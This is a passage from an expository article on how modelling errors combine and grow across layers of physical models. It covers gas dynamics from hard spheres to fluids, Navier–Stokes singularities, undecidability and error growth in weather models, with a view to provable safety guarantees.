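Physical errors are measured in units such as degrees, volts or metres. These distances obey the triangle inequality, but a map between levels can stretch them. Beckers and colleagues show that the order of the steps then matters. If an exact coarse-graining comes first and an approximation with error $\alpha$ second, the total error is $\alpha$. If the approximation comes first, the total can be as large as $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which the map stretches the difference between the two fine models. They also show that some links cannot be split into two such steps, in which case the modeller has to bound the error of the whole link directly.

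Averaging does not amplify errors. If the speed of every molecule is wrong by at most 1 m/s, their average speed is wrong by at most 1 m/s. But a threshold can turn an arbitrarily small error into a wrong coarse state. If the coarse model records only whether the coolant is above 300 °C, fine-level predictions of 299.99 °C and 300.01 °C produce opposite coarse states, even though they differ by only 0.02 °C.

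A margin around the threshold solves this problem, and digital electronics relies on one. In one of Méloux and colleagues' test circuits, the map assigns 0 to voltages between −0.5 and 0.5, 1 to those between 4.5 and 5.5, and no value to those in between. A 5-volt signal with an error of 0.3 volts still maps to 1, so the error disappears at the next level. Engineers can therefore describe a working processor by its transistors, logic gates or instructions without small errors building up from one description to the next.

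Most physical stacks have no such gap between permitted values. One level calculates a number and the next uses it as an input. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the error that link $i$ adds when its input is exact, and let $L_i$ be the most by which it multiplies an error in its input. After the first link the error is at most $\varepsilon_1$, and after the second it is at most $\varepsilon_2 + L_2\varepsilon_1$. After the third it is at most

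$$\varepsilon_3 + L_3\varepsilon_2 + L_3L_2\varepsilon_1.$$

If every $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and every $L$ is 5, the total for three links is $0.01 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.31$. The lowest link contributes four fifths of it. Halving that link's own error reduces the total to 0.185, while halving the top link's error reduces it only to 0.305. With ten links, the total would be about 24,000, too large to be a useful limit. If every $L$ is one half, the total stays below 0.02 however many links there are.

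Chemical reactions show how large the multiplication can be. A reaction has to cross an energy barrier $E$, and its rate is roughly proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, about room temperature, $k_BT$ is 0.0259 electronvolts (eV). An error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the rate by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.0259}$, or about 48.

Suppose such a reaction destroys a seal, and the calculated barrier is 0.1 eV too high. Correcting the barrier would change the model's prediction from one failure per 1,000 years to one per 21 years, and the chance of failure within a year from 0.1% to 4.7%. Computational chemists conventionally aim for an accuracy of one kilocalorie per mole, or 0.043 eV, but an error of that size still changes the rate about fivefold. To get the rate right within 10%, they would need the barrier to within about 0.0025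 eV. The effect is smaller at higher temperatures. At 1,000 K, an error of 0.1 eV changes the rate only about threefold.

Engineers can interrupt this multiplication by measuring an intermediate quantity. If they measure the reaction rate to within 10%, the error in the calculated barrier no longer affects the levels above. The proof then starts from the measured rate and covers only conditions in which that measurement applies.

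### How accurate must a model be for rare events?

Suppose a coarse model gives a harm a probability of one in a million, and its total variation distance from the fine model is 0.001. The probability in the fine model can be anywhere from zero to about one in a thousand (0.1001%). The coarse model's estimate barely affects this upper limit, which would be 0.1% even if the estimate were zero. The distances of all the links must add up to at most one in a million for the bound to prove that the true probability is at most two in a million.

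A limit on the KL divergence can be more informative, but it also leaves a wide gap. Let $p$ be the true probability of harm, $q$ the model's probability and $D$ the KL divergence of the truth from the model. Merge all outcomes into two, "harm" and "no harm". Merging cannot increase the divergence, so

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le D.$$

When $p$ and $q$ are small, the second term is close to $q - p$, and the condition becomes

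$$p\left(\ln\frac{p}{q} - 1\right) + q \le D.$$

If $q = 10^{-6}$ and $D = 0.02$, then $p = 0.00287$ satisfies the equation, since $0.00287 \times (7.96 - 1)$ is about 0.02. The true probability can therefore be as high as about 0.29%, or 2,900 times the model's figure. This worst case can actually occur, when the harm has that probability and all other outcomes keep the same proportions to one another as in the model. Converting the divergence to total variation distance first, with the formula $\sqrt{D/2}$, would give a much looser limit of 10%.

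| KL divergence of truth from model | Highest true probability if the model says one in a million | Ratio to the model's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.29% | 2,900 |
| 0.005 | 0.087% | 870 |
| 0.001 | 0.023% | 230 |
| 0.000014 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 0.00000039 | 0.0002% | 2 |

Legoll and Lelièvre's theorem gave an error limit of 0.005 for a simple two-variable system. Even that limit is more than 10,000 times too large for estimating a one-in-a-million risk to within a factor of two.

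The direction of the divergence also matters. If the proven bound is instead that the KL divergence of the model from the truth is at most 0.02, the true probability of the harm can be about 2%. This version weights outcomes by the model's probabilities, so a harm to which the model assigns almost no probability contributes very little to the divergence.

Limits on the probability of a particular harm can be chained across levels, even though KL divergences don't add up. The two-outcome inequality gives a limit for the top link, which becomes $q$ in the inequality for the next link, and so on down. If each link has a divergence of 0.02, a probability of one in a million at the top can become 0.29% after one link, 1.9% after two and 5.2% after three.

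For rare events, an error bound needs to limit the ratio between two models' probabilities instead of the difference. If each model assigns a harm at most twice the probability that the next coarser model does, then a probability of one in a million in the coarsest model can grow to at most eight in a million after three links. But a ratio limit is harder to prove because it has to hold for the rare harm itself, and a model can be accurate about nearly everything else yet omit the one sequence of events that leads to that harm.

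Sound abstractions do better still, with a ratio of one. If each model in the stack allows everything the next finer one can do, the top model allows everything the bottom one can do, so a limit of one in a million proved for the top model also holds for the bottom one, however many levels there are. But each level may loosen the limit, as the interval model of the pump did, so a limit that low may be harder to prove at the top when there are more levels.

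## How far has a real chain of physical levels been proved?

The best test of these ideas on real physics is a chain of three levels that describe a gas. The bottom level consists of hard spheres that move and collide according to Newton's laws. The middle level is the Boltzmann equation of 1872, which tracks only how many molecules have each position and velocity. The top level consists of the equations of fluid flow. In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to derive the top level from the bottom one, as part of his sixth problem. *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) does this for a dilute gas.

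### From colliding spheres to the Boltzmann equation

The bottom level has about $N$ spheres of diameter $\varepsilon$ in a box with sides of length 1. A sphere that leaves through one wall comes back in through the opposite wall. At the start, the positions and velocities are random and independent, except that spheres cannot overlap.

Let $n(t,x,v)$ be the density of spheres at position $x$ with velocity $v$. Collisions change $n$ at a rate that depends on how often pairs of spheres meet. The statistics of pairs depend on those of triples, and so on, much like the averages in turbulence. Boltzmann's closure treats two spheres that are about to collide as independent, which gives

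$$\partial_t n + v \cdot \nabla_x n = \alpha\, Q(n,n), \qquad \alpha = N\varepsilon^2.$$

The left side describes free flight, and $Q$ counts the spheres that collisions knock into and out of each velocity. Up to a constant factor, $\alpha$ is the number of collisions a sphere has per unit of time.

The closure is only approximate, because a collision leaves two spheres with correlated velocities. They are therefore not independent if they meet again, directly or through a chain of other spheres. Such meetings become rarer as the spheres shrink, so the kinetic limit takes $\varepsilon$ to zero and $N$ to infinity while $\alpha$ stays fixed.

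In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the closure becomes exact in this limit, but only for a fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions. In ordinary air that average is about 0.14 nanoseconds. A gas starts to behave like a fluid only after each molecule has collided many times. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) explains that Hilbert's programme therefore needs a proof that holds for much longer times. For decades mathematicians could prove this only for gases close to a vacuum or for simplified, linear versions of the problem.

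Deng and colleagues removed this restriction, first for open space and then for the box. Their theorem holds as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution. They divide the period into short layers and, at the end of each, track how far groups of spheres have departed from independence. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (2026) traces this idea to earlier work by Deng and Hani on waves. The proof represents each history of repeated collisions as a diagram, then uses an algorithm to cut the diagram into small pieces whose probabilities are easier to bound.

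The box made the proof harder. In open space, a fixed group of spheres eventually flies apart, so it can have only a limited number of collisions. In the box there is no such limit, but two spheres can collide twice in a row only if their relative velocity points almost exactly from the box to one of its periodic copies. Only a fraction of order $\varepsilon^2$ of velocities meet this condition, or about 10⁻¹⁹ for air in a box one metre wide.

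For a group of $s$ spheres, let $f_s$ be their true joint density, suitably scaled. The theorem says that

$$\int \Big| f_s - \prod_{j=1}^{s} n(t,x_j,v_j) \Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon^{\theta},$$

with the product set to zero wherever spheres would overlap. The exponent $\theta$ is positive and depends only on the dimension. The bound covers groups of up to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ spheres, or 21 molecules in the example of air. For one sphere, the left side is essentially twice the total variation distance, which adds up across levels. For larger groups the theorem proves the independence that Boltzmann assumed.

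Both models must start from the random state described above. If someone could stop the gas and exactly reverse every velocity, it would retrace its path back to the initial state. The Boltzmann equation would get this wrong, because its solutions only ever move towards equilibrium. This does not contradict the theorem, because the reversed velocities depend in detail on past collisions and are far from independent. Like the pump model, the Boltzmann equation can be accurate for a typical member of a population and badly wrong for a special one.

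### From the Boltzmann equation to a fluid

In the hydrodynamic limit, collisions become ever more frequent, so $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Collisions then push the velocities at each point towards a bell-shaped distribution fixed by the local density, average velocity and temperature. These quantities obey the fluid equations. Mathematicians already understood this part of the chain fairly well, and Deng and colleagues combined existing theorems with their own.

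The error bounds depend on $\delta = 1/\alpha$. For the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which describe slow flow with small variations in density and temperature, the distribution of the spheres differs from the fluid prediction by at most a constant times $\delta^{3/2}$. The flow itself differs from a gas at rest by an amount of size $\delta$, so the error relative to the flow is of order $\sqrt{\delta}$. For the compressible Euler equations, which have no viscosity and allow speeds comparable to the speed of sound, the error in the distribution is of order $\delta$. These results give the rate at which the error shrinks but not the constant.

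If the constant were close to 1, the error in the link between the Boltzmann equation and the fluid would be only about 0.05% for air in a box one metre wide, where $\delta$ is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and $\sqrt{\delta}$ is about 0.0005. The problem is the link between the spheres and the Boltzmann equation.

### Putting in the numbers for air

The theorem about the spheres has a condition:

$$\max(1,\alpha)\cdot\max(1,A)\cdot\max(1,t) \;\ll\; \sqrt{\log\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

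Here $t$ is the length of the period, and $A$ is an upper bound on the size of the Boltzmann solution, measured with extra weight on fast molecules. $\ll$ means "smaller by a sufficiently large factor", and the theorem gives no value for that factor.

An air molecule is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ m across, so in a one-metre box $\varepsilon$ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Then $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 21.7, its logarithm is 3.08, and the right side is 1.75. The box holds about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, which makes $\alpha$ about 3 × 10⁶. The left side is therefore too large by a factor of nearly two million, even if $A$ and $t$ are no more than 1. A $t$ of 1 is only about 3 milliseconds, the time a typical molecule would take to cross the box if it were empty.

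The mismatch is worse for the Navier–Stokes limit. Slow flows take a long time to develop, so $t$ must also be of order $\alpha$, and the left side becomes about 10¹³.

Smaller molecules would barely help, because a double logarithm grows very slowly. The table shows how small the spheres must be if the left side only has to be less than the right, with $A$ and $t$ at most 1.

| Collision rate $\alpha$ | Sphere diameter must be below (side of box = 1) | Side of the box if the spheres are as big as air molecules |
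|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 micrometres |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁴ m, over 1,000 times the distance to the Sun |
| 3 | about 10⁻³⁵¹⁹ | about 10³⁵¹⁰ m |
| 10 | a decimal point followed by about 10⁴³ zeros | a number of metres with about 10⁴³ digits |

For $\alpha = 10$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ has to exceed $e^{100}$. The observable universe is only about 10²⁷ m across.

Suppose we ignored the condition and used the error bound anyway. Deng and colleagues bound the mean squared difference between the spheres' velocity, averaged over a region, and the Boltzmann prediction by $\delta^{-2}\varepsilon^{\theta}$. This is in units where the flow velocity is about 1, which for this box means a draught of roughly a tenth of a millimetre a second. The factor $\delta^{-2}$ is about 10¹³ for air because the flow is such a small part of the molecular motion. The theorem doesn't give a value for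 $\theta$, but even if $\theta$ were 1, the bound would be several thousand. If the molecules were independent, their random motion would contribute less than 10⁻¹² to the actual mean squared difference.

The theorem explains why the levels agree, but it gives no usable error bound for a room of air. Experiments show that the fluid equations describe air extremely well, so the limitation is in the proof. Deng and colleagues say that widening the range of $t$ seems hard with their methods, and no better rate appears to have been published since. A safety case that includes this link would have to take its error from measurement.

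### Dense fluids and rare events

Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it settles Hilbert's question. The spheres fill a fraction of the box of order $N\varepsilon^3 = \alpha\varepsilon$, which goes to zero in the limit, so the theorem applies to a dilute gas and not to a liquid, which is dense and held together by attractive forces. Gao also argues that Boltzmann's closure fails in a dense fluid because the same molecules collide repeatedly, so the top level can't be derived from the middle one there. Deng and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

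The objection about density is correct and matters for the power plant. $N\varepsilon^3$ is about 0.001 for air but about 0.7 for water, so the theorem does not cover the water in a cooling loop, even in principle. *On particles and waves*, a 2026 survey that credits Deng and colleagues with solving the problem, likewise limits the result to a rarefied gas of hard spheres.

Gao's argument about the closure is a weaker criticism of the theorem. He describes the derivation as enforcing independence between molecules, but Deng and colleagues assume independence only at the start and prove that it persists. He also considers the case where $\alpha$ grows as fast as $1/\varepsilon$, which would make the gas dense, but the condition with the double logarithm rules this out.

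Real molecules aren't hard spheres either. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, from November 2026, aims to extend the long-time result to molecules that repel each other over a short distance, still in a rarefied gas. When forces have a long range, many weak encounters add up to an infinite collision rate, which *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* identifies as the main difficulty.

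That exposition also raises the question of whether the new techniques can handle fluctuations and large deviations. Large deviation theory estimates the probability that a gas departs substantially from its typical behaviour, for example that the pressure on a valve briefly doubles. A limit of one in a million would need this kind of result. The current theorem bounds only a total variation distance, which gives little information about rare events unless it is extremely small.

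### When the fluid equations break down

The fluid limits assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution for the whole period. The incompressible Navier–Stokes equations always have one in two dimensions. Whether they always have one in three dimensions was a Millennium Prize Problem until September 2026, when an AI system at OpenAI proved that a solution can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the result together with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

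OpenAI's proof, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a fluid flow that starts at rest. A smooth force pushes the fluid within a bounded region for a limited time. The fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, which mathematicians call a singularity.

The fluid forms a thin, spinning column. It spirals inward and leaves along the axis, upwards and downwards. Fluid that moves inward spins faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms. Viscosity carries the spin outwards again, but the inflow keeps up with the loss. If $\tau$ is the time left before the singularity, the size and speed of the column's core follow

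$$\text{radius} \sim \tau^{1/2}, \qquad \text{height} \sim \tau^{1/2-h}, \qquad \text{speed} \sim \tau^{-1/2-h},$$

where $h$ is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. When $\tau$ becomes 10,000 times smaller, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the speed grows by slightly more than 100. The core's volume falls by a factor of almost a million. Its kinetic energy, which is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, therefore falls too, by a factor of nearly 100.

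The column alone would need a force that becomes infinite around its edge, so it does not satisfy the equations with a smooth force. The construction adds ripples there whose velocities average to zero, although the products of those velocities do not. The averages of these products, which also keep Reynolds's equations from closing, carry just enough momentum to cancel the infinite part of the force.

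In September, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported the objection that many experts think of the problem as having no outside force, and that it was unclear whether the method could work without one. Two months later, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that a singularity can form with no force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) outlines their strategy. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous error bound then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. The reasoning is similar to that for the two heated tanks.

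Neither proof means that water in a pipe might suddenly move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the equations assume a fluid can be divided into ever smaller parts, whereas real fluids consist of molecules. Roughly, ignoring constants and the small number $h$, the core's speed times its radius stays equal to the viscosity $\nu$. In air, $\nu$ is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s, so the speed would reach that of sound, 340 m/s, when the radius is about 44 nanometres. An air molecule travels about 66 nanometres between collisions. By then the air is neither continuous on the scale of the core nor incompressible, so the equations no longer apply.

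OpenAI also concludes in its announcement that one would have to follow the particles individually past the breakdown. Hassanzadeh, a scientist commenting on an earlier search for singularities in the Euler equations, told Physics World that a singularity only shows that some physics is missing from the equations (*Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*).

For a layered model, the result proves that a coarse level can start within its domain of validity and leave it under its own equations. A guarantee at the fluid level should therefore include conditions such as a maximum speed and a smallest length over which the flow changes, along with a proof that the flow meets them. A limit on total energy would not be enough, because the singular flow satisfies one throughout. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) had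 already altered the equations while preserving their energy balance and essentially all the standard estimates of their nonlinear term, and shown that a singularity could still develop.

### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Tao also suggested that a fluid might form a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself. OpenAI's vortex performs no computation, but other flows can, which may limit what can be proved about physical models. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. If a physical system can run any program, some questions about its future are undecidable too.

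In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2021), Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Presas constructed such a flow for a fluid without viscosity that moves steadily through a specially curved three-dimensional space. A speck carried by the flow enters a certain region exactly when a corresponding program stops. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every starting point, whether the speck will enter the region, even though the equations and the flow are known exactly. If entering the region represented harm, a safety verifier would have the same limit.

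Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf found a similar obstacle between levels in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). A material's spectral gap is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest energy state to the next one, in the limit of an infinitely large sample, and it strongly affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. They designed interactions between neighbouring quantum particles on a grid so that the existence of a gap depends on whether a program stops. No algorithm can decide from the interactions alone whether such a material has a gap. A sample may also appear to have no gap until it reaches some enormous size, so simulations of small samples can't settle the question either.

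In *Uncomputably complex renormalisation group flows* (2022), Watson, Onorati and Cubitt applied repeated coarse-graining, which physicists call renormalisation, to a material of this type. Each step replaces blocks of particles with single, larger ones and adjusts the interactions to match. A computer can carry out every step, but no algorithm can predict in general where the sequence ends up. A stack of models can therefore have an uncomputable limit even when every link in it is computable.

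These theorems do not rule out useful guarantees, because they concern unlimited time or unlimited size, whereas a guarantee has a fixed time horizon and a power plant is finite. For a finite Markov chain over 50 steps, a computer can always calculate the probability of harm, though for a large enough chain this could take impractically long. Undecidability means that no single method can answer every case in a family, but a verifier may still prove many cases safe and reject the rest.

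Coarse-graining can make an undecidable system predictable. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse models for 240 of the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 146, for instance, produces irregular patterns. Its coarse model divides the cells into groups of three and includes only whether each group is all 1s at every third step. A group is all 1s exactly when it and both neighbouring groups were all 1s three steps earlier, so the model can predict these groups without tracking the irregular detail.

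Rule 110 can run any program, yet it has an exact coarse model. The sequence 01010 can never appear after the first step, so a model that records only whether each group of five cells is 01010 will always be right if it predicts "no" from then on. This model is almost useless, like a lumped Markov chain that cannot represent the harm in question.

Noise weakens the undecidability results further. To run an arbitrarily long program in a bounded space, a flow must store information in ever finer differences of position. Noise of any fixed strength erases differences below a certain size. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas showed in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012) that no algorithm can compute the long-run statistics of some systems, but that adding a small amount of random noise makes those statistics computable.

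The most relevant result for safety is in Asarin and Bouajjani's *Perturbed Turing machines and hybrid systems* (2001). For the broad classes of systems they studied, an algorithm can eventually prove a system safe if the system can't reach a harmful state even when small disturbances of some fixed size push it at every step. One way is to build sound abstractions of the disturbed system on ever finer grids until no path leads to harm. The size of the disturbance acts as a safety margin. The algorithm doesn't require this margin as an input, but a smaller margin requires a finer grid, and the algorithm may run forever on a system that is safe with no margin.

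## What happens to the error over time?

A guarantee covers a period of time. During that period, the coarse model keeps making new errors, and the system's dynamics amplify or shrink the existing ones. An error of one part in a thousand can therefore make one prediction useless within minutes but stay harmless in another for years.

### Growth, drift and contraction

Suppose the coarse model gets the rate of change of some quantity wrong by at most $\delta$. Let $E$ be the distance between the true and predicted values, starting from zero. If neighbouring trajectories separate at a rate of at most $L$, then

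$$\frac{dE}{dt} \le LE + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E(t) \le \frac{\delta}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right).$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, $L = 1$ and $t = 10$, this bound is 22. In a contracting system, neighbouring trajectories approach each other at some rate $c$. Replacing $L$ with $-c$ gives

$$E(t) \le \frac{\delta}{c}\left(1 - e^{-ct}\right) \le \frac{\delta}{c},$$

so with $c = 1$ the error never exceeds 0.001. If trajectories neither separate nor converge, the errors simply add up, to at most $\delta t$.

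| Time | Bound if trajectories separate ($L = 1$) | Bound if they keep their distance | Bound if they converge ($c = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 22 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 490,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Where trajectories separate, improving the model keeps the error bound small enough for only a little longer. If the proof allows an error of up to 0.1, the bound stays below that limit for 4.6 units of time. Making the model a thousand times more accurate extends this to only 11.5 units.

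Engineers can often calculate a Lipschitz constant for the equations and use it as $L$, but the resulting bound can be far too large because the constant doesn't account for direction. For a frictionless oscillator, $x' = v$ and $v' = -x$, the constant is 1, which gives the bound of 22 at time 10. The motion is a rotation, which preserves distances, so the error is at most $\delta t$, or 0.01. The bound of 22 is still correct, but it is 2,200 times larger than it needs to be.

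### What feedback changes

A controller can turn an expanding system into a contracting one. A crude model of a pole balanced upright is $x' = x + u$, where $x$ is the tilt and $u$ is the push from a motor. Without the motor, trajectories separate at a rate of 1. If the controller measures the tilt and applies $u = -3x$, then $x' = -2x$, and trajectories converge at a rate of 2. A model whose error in $x'$ is at most 0.001 then mispredicts the tilt by at most 0.0005 over any length of time.

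This works because the controller responds to the actual tilt, including any part the model failed to predict. Weather forecasters also take new measurements, but these only correct the next forecast and do not push the atmosphere back towards the old one. A guarantee about the pole can rely on next week's measurements because the controller will act on them. Engineers can also add friction or avoid operating conditions in which small causes have large effects, and nobody can do that for the weather.

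Sensor error and motor strength limit what feedback can correct. If the sensor is wrong by up to 0.01, the controller's push is off by up to 0.03, and the error bound rises from 0.0005 to 0.0155. A motor with a maximum strength of 0.5 cannot recover a pole whose tilt exceeds 0.5. The proof must therefore show that the system stays in the region where the contraction holds.

Controllers also act on only some of the variables. A power plant may regulate its coolant temperature closely while its pipes wear thin. The wear is a running total, so an error of $\delta$ in its rate becomes an error of $\delta t$ after time $t$. A crack that grows faster as it gets longer magnifies errors in its length. Errors in the same plant can therefore contract, drift or grow, depending on the variable, and a prediction horizon that suits the temperature may be far too long for the cracks.

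### Errors that occur by chance

Dalrymple and colleagues give the counterpart for probabilities, a factor of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ for a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each of $n$ steps. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and one step per second, the factor is 99.9% after 1,000 steps (17 minutes) and 37% after a million (12 days).

To keep the figure at 99.9% for a million steps, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-9}$. Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that $\epsilon$ is that small would take about three billion steps without an error, or 95 years at one step per second.

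The formula also requires $\epsilon$ to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If $\epsilon$ limits only each step's overall chance of error, the errors might fall in different runs, and the best provable lower bound on the chance of no errors in $n$ steps is $1 - n\epsilon$, which is 99.9% after 1,000 steps but zero after a million.

The proof also has to define "wrong". A model with a closure is slightly wrong at almost every step, so $\epsilon$ would be close to 1 if every discrepancy counted. The proof has to set a tolerance, define $\epsilon$ as the chance that the error at a step exceeds it, and use the bounds on growth or contraction to handle the smaller errors.

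### A horizon that accuracy cannot extend

With a fixed $L$, a modeller can reach any horizon by making the errors small enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in some fluids, certain horizons stay out of reach however small the errors are. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposed that observers cannot distinguish certain deterministic flows from random ones. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error confined to the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast of those eddies, then of eddies twice as large, and so on up to the size of a storm.

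Lecture slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, ECMWF (2017), give a short version of the argument. Let $E(k)$ be the flow's kinetic energy at wavenumber $k$, which is large for small eddies. The time an error needs to reach eddies of twice the size is roughly

$$\tau(k) = k^{-3/2} E(k)^{-1/2}.$$

If $E(k)$ is proportional to $k^{-p}$, then $\tau$ is proportional to $k^{-(3-p)/2}$. For $p = 5/3$, the usual value in three-dimensional turbulence, each halving of the eddy size multiplies the time by 0.63. Suppose the last doubling, to the largest eddies, takes a day. The total time is then

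$$1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots = 2.7 \text{ days},$$

even if the error starts in infinitely small eddies. An error that starts in eddies a thousandth of the largest size already takes all but 38 minutes of this, so no improvement in the measurements could gain more than 38 minutes.

The sum is finite only if $p$ is less than 3. At $p = 3$ every doubling takes equally long, so reducing the starting error can extend the time without limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's model, which is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised the results for $p = 5/3$, although theory and observation favour $p = 3$ at the scale of weather systems.

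Durran and Gingrich (2014) question how much the smallest eddies matter in practice. In simulations of two winter storms, the differences between the starting states were greatest at the longest wavelengths. They conclude that errors already present at large scales may often limit forecasts before errors from the smallest scales reach them.

By this argument, no single $L$ suits every level of a layered model. In turbulence, errors grow faster as a model includes smaller eddies, down to the scale at which viscosity smooths the flow. A finer model makes smaller errors but magnifies them faster, so a bound that uses the fastest rate can get worse as the model improves.

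### Accurate forecasts with the wrong error growth

Machine-learned weather models now match or beat physics-based ones on many measures, but they do not reproduce this rapid growth. Selz and Craig showed this for Pangu-Weather, a neural network that makes a single forecast from each starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) cites a similar test suggesting that GenCast, which produces a range of forecasts, underestimates the growth at very large and very small scales.

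*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the cause to coarse-graining of the training data. The researchers used a standard test system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which tiny errors grow, was about an eighth of the true one. A network of the same design, trained on every variable at every time step, reproduced the fast growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

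They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Small errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network and much faster in the 1-hour one, where they spread from small scales to large. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with the 1-hour one. Part of that difference may come from the 1-hour network taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that the 1-hour network produces more small-scale variation than its training data contain, so the fast error growth is not necessarily the real effect.

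One test ran the weather backwards. Friction and mixing erase differences, so reversing them should make errors grow rapidly, and conventional simulations of the test system do blow up when run in reverse. But the networks had learned a smoother system than the real one, so a network trained to predict earlier weather was useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecasting network.

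A coarse model can therefore be accurate *because* it leaves out the variables through which errors grow. But the same omission makes the model a poor basis for judging its reliability. An engineer who estimates $L$ from such a model, or runs it from many nearly identical starting states to see how far the runs diverge, will underestimate how fast small errors grow in the fine system.

This also complicates a challenge to the traditional two-week limit on weather forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, another learned model, to minimise its errors and obtained skilful predictions of past weather to at least 33 days. The adjustment used data on the weather that followed, which forecasters don't have in advance. The same starting states helped Pangu-Weather much less, so some of the adjustments probably compensated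 for GraphCast's own flaws. If GraphCast's errors grow as slowly as those of similar models, the 33-day result is weak evidence about how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

### Averages without trajectories

A proof may not need the model to predict the trajectory accurately. For example, an operator might only want to limit the share of time that a machine spends too hot, and a model could get that share right even if it mistimed every hot spell.

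One reason for hope is shadowing, in which a model's path stays close to a true path that starts from a slightly different point. Suppose the true rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2, and a model wrongly adds 0.005 at each step. Starting from the same number, the model's error is 0.075 after four steps and 0.315 after six. But if we add 0.005 to every number on the model's path, again dropping any whole part, we get an exact path of the true rule.

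The shadowing lemma extends this to uniformly hyperbolic systems, in which small differences steadily grow in some directions and shrink in the others. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) points out that even Lorenz's 1963 equations, the best-known example of chaos, are not uniformly hyperbolic.

Shadowing doesn't guarantee correct long-run averages either, because the true path a model follows can be atypical. Under the doubling rule, almost every starting number leads to a path that spends half its time above 0.5. But doubling moves every binary digit one place to the left, so a computer that stores 50 binary digits will reach exactly 0 within 50 steps and stay there. The computed path is exactly the true path from the rounded starting number, yet it spends no time above 0.5 in the long run.

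Averages are safer in a random system that forgets its past. Let $\epsilon$ now be the largest total variation distance between two Markov chains' predictions for the next step. Suppose each step of one chain shrinks the distance between any two distributions by a factor of at least $\rho < 1$. Its long-run distribution $\pi$ and that of the other chain, $\hat\pi$, both stay the same from step to step, so their distance $d$ must satisfy $d \le \rho d + \epsilon$. Therefore

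$$d(\pi, \hat\pi) \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

For example, suppose a running machine stops with probability 0.01 in each step, and a stopped one restarts with probability 0.19. It is stopped 5% of the time, and $\rho$ is 0.8. If a model uses 0.011 for the chance of stopping, the bound on the error in the share of time stopped is 0.5 percentage points, and the true error is 0.47 points. A slower machine might stop with probability 0.0001 and restart with probability 0.0009. The same error of 0.001 in the chance of stopping then raises the share from 10% to 55%, and the bound is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

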